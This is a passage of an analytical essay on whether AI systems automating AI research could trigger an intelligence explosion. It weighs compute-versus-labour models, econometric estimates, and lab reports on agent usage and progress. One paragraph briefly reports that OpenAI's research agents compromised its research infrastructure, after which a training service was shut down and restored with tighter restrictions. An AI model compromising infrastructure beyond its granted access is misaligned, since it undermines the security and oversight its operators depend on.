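The estimates of r may also be too high. They come from years when compute grew quickly, and some algorithmic gains, such as the switch to transformers, were much larger at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, the same research might have achieved less. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

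### More researchers or better ones

Under the formula, a large enough number of weak researchers is equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets vast amounts of some kinds of work but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough, and each has its own version of r.

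For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These rates give the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work people still do. This gives a much higher value of 3.45.

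All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the choice of ranges. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

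The capability estimate assumes that an AI system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. This is a doubtful way to measure research. An expert might need only an afternoon to choose which of ten ideas should get a month of computing time, but this could be among the last tasks that AI learns to do well.

The model also includes only the chips that run artificial researchers and leaves out those needed to test their ideas. The dispute over whether AI doing AI research could replace more compute centres on the chips needed for testing.

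### Thinking and testing

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new training idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. For each final run, that 90% is enough for nine experiments of the same size or 9,000 experiments a thousandth of the size.

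If small experiments reliably predict what will work at full size, millions of AI researchers could learn a great deal from 9,000 well-designed small experiments. If they don't, those researchers will have only nine useful experiments to share. Economists would call research labour and compute substitutes in the first case and complements in the second.

A standard formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, covers both:

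F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

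Suppose γ is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, so F is 1. Labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed.

- If σ is 2, F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)² = 5.5², or about 30.
- If σ is 0.5, F = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 2.

In the first case, the laboratory gets 30 times as much effective research without new chips. In the second it gets twice as much, and even a million times as much labour would not increase that further. Doubling the experimental compute as well would bring F to almost 4, so by that point adding chips would help far more than adding researchers. A smaller weight on compute would raise the limit, for example to 4 if γ were 0.25, but would not remove it.

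Therefore, if σ is below 1, the loop speeds up research once and then stalls. An explosion could still happen only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, but then human researchers could eventually cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace labour with compute, the more it should increase its compute per employee in response.

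Their first calculation used the raw quantity of compute and gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages. In the example above, the same value means that a hundredfold increase in labour raises effective research about 35-fold.

Their second calculation assumed that the useful input is the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grew, each experiment needed more compute, and its price rose faster than wages even though each FLOP became cheaper. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they had no good replacement for it. This calculation gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds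 nothing without extra experiments.

Neither answer deserves much confidence, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but that number is what the second calculation is about. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. The staff numbers also include people outside research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

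Other evidence on whether small experiments predict results at scale is mixed. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, which suggests that small experiments can be very informative. But some reinforcement learning methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones, and a researcher testing only small models would have badly underestimated the transformer.

Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms would also ease the shortage of experiments, since past algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. A laboratory whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at last year's level of performance. But Chan and colleagues note that the same improvement makes the next full-size model more powerful, so the laboratory can run no more experiments at that model's level than before. The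 extra experiments help only if their lessons still apply to the next model.

### Time, teamwork and narrow gains

Some research takes a long time no matter how many researchers and chips are available. In the fastest row of the table above, the ninth doubling takes ten days, but training a frontier model from scratch can take three months or more. A lab could instead keep improving an existing model, or use more efficient algorithms to finish each run sooner. But an efficiency gain that shortens a run can't also make the resulting model more capable.

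Research would also be hard to divide among millions of workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual formula for assuming that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Under that formula, going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 would help as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, which Amdahl's law makes very unlikely. Epoch AI still thinks automated research would probably produce an explosion, though, as the title suggests, these constraints could delay it.

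Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only some parts of the work, which would cause a temporary spurt. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed, its speed can at most double. AI is also likely to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less where a proper test takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

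AI could also start improving faster at the skills needed for AI research without doing so at other skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI system might become superhuman at improving algorithms while its abilities in law or biology improved slowly for lack of data. It would fall well short of superintelligence, though it might help find methods that learn from less data.

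### A loop that includes new chips

Some models of recursive self-improvement allow chips to improve too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would then speed up software research. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

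A simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress reached a singularity, meaning growth without limit in a finite time, within six years. This happened when AI did all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Tasks that AI could not yet do slowed growth but did not prevent the singularity if automation advanced quickly enough.

The six-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that software research is already fully automated. It is also little help in judging whether AI research could replace compute, because the two increase together in this model. A software-only explosion needs a higher return on software research, since hardware and investment don't add to the feedback loop. If the wider model is closer to the truth, automated research would be a reason to expect more data centres.

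Pachocki, at OpenAI, takes a similar view. He writes that automated AI research is "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", and he expects it to improve the hardware as well. Automated researchers run on chips, so a company with ten times as many chips can start with ten times as many researchers. Even in a software explosion, the owner of the largest data centres would have an advantage.

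### What OpenAI measures

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

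By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, people had worked more total hours than agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the unit counts running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, often from several agents working at once. Six hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours that lead to a discovery.

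The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest users, the top tenth, each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. AI research labour therefore already uses a considerable amount of compute.

Researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute grew significantly over the same period, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents contributed. The count also doesn't include the size of experiments, so the average experiment may have become smaller. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor for progress" and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease, which the complements view would predict.

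People still did much of the difficult work. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Agents were particularly good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Fewer researchers came to several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

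An interruption that summer gave some indirect evidence about the value of chips. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it imposed further security rules on Astra, the model it was about to release. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. By these figures, the increase made up for about 85% of the fall, and the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

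So OpenAI's researchers had other uses for the chips almost immediately. We would expect this if good experiments were waiting for compute, and it fits poorly with the idea that chips sat idle for lack of researchers. But OpenAI has not said how valuable the replacement work was. Researchers may have used the free chips for experiments they had earlier judged not worth running.

AI systems that do research can also get more work out of the chips a company already has. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that in 2025 found algorithms that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20%, which let the same budget do 25% more work. OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled each year, so construction would take two to three months to add as much. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that other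 improvements raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%.

### From activity to progress

Anthropic reports an even larger shift of work from people to AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

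Neither figure translates directly into faster progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, it would all take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The effect could be larger if AI also helped people with the rest, or smaller if they had to spend more time checking its work. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Laboratories have mostly published figures on the share of tasks.

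Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would begin to sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The gains reported for AI engineers since the launch of coding agents suggest about 9% per point, which is below the threshold but has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A year of recent progress is about 14 points. If the gains compound, that would make research 3.3 times as productive at 9% per point and seven times as productive at 15%.

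In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). A 3.3-fold gain in a single year should have been visible. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

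This is the most direct evidence from any laboratory about the link between activity and progress, and it favours compute. It is also harder to dismiss as marketing, since a report of self-improving AI would have attracted more attention. But Google DeepMind used its own index, and it attributed Argon's score to compute without a controlled comparison.

However, in an interview published seven weeks later, on 29 November, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Something may have changed in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely for any help that AI gives in building its successors. People also tend to sound more enthusiastic in an interview about successful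 products than in a technical report.

The two statements could both be true. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may have supplied much of that extra effort. In that case, progress would have slowed without AI, even though the recorded rate of improvement is steady. Activity figures don't show how fast progress would have been without the agents, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute laboratories use to run them for research.
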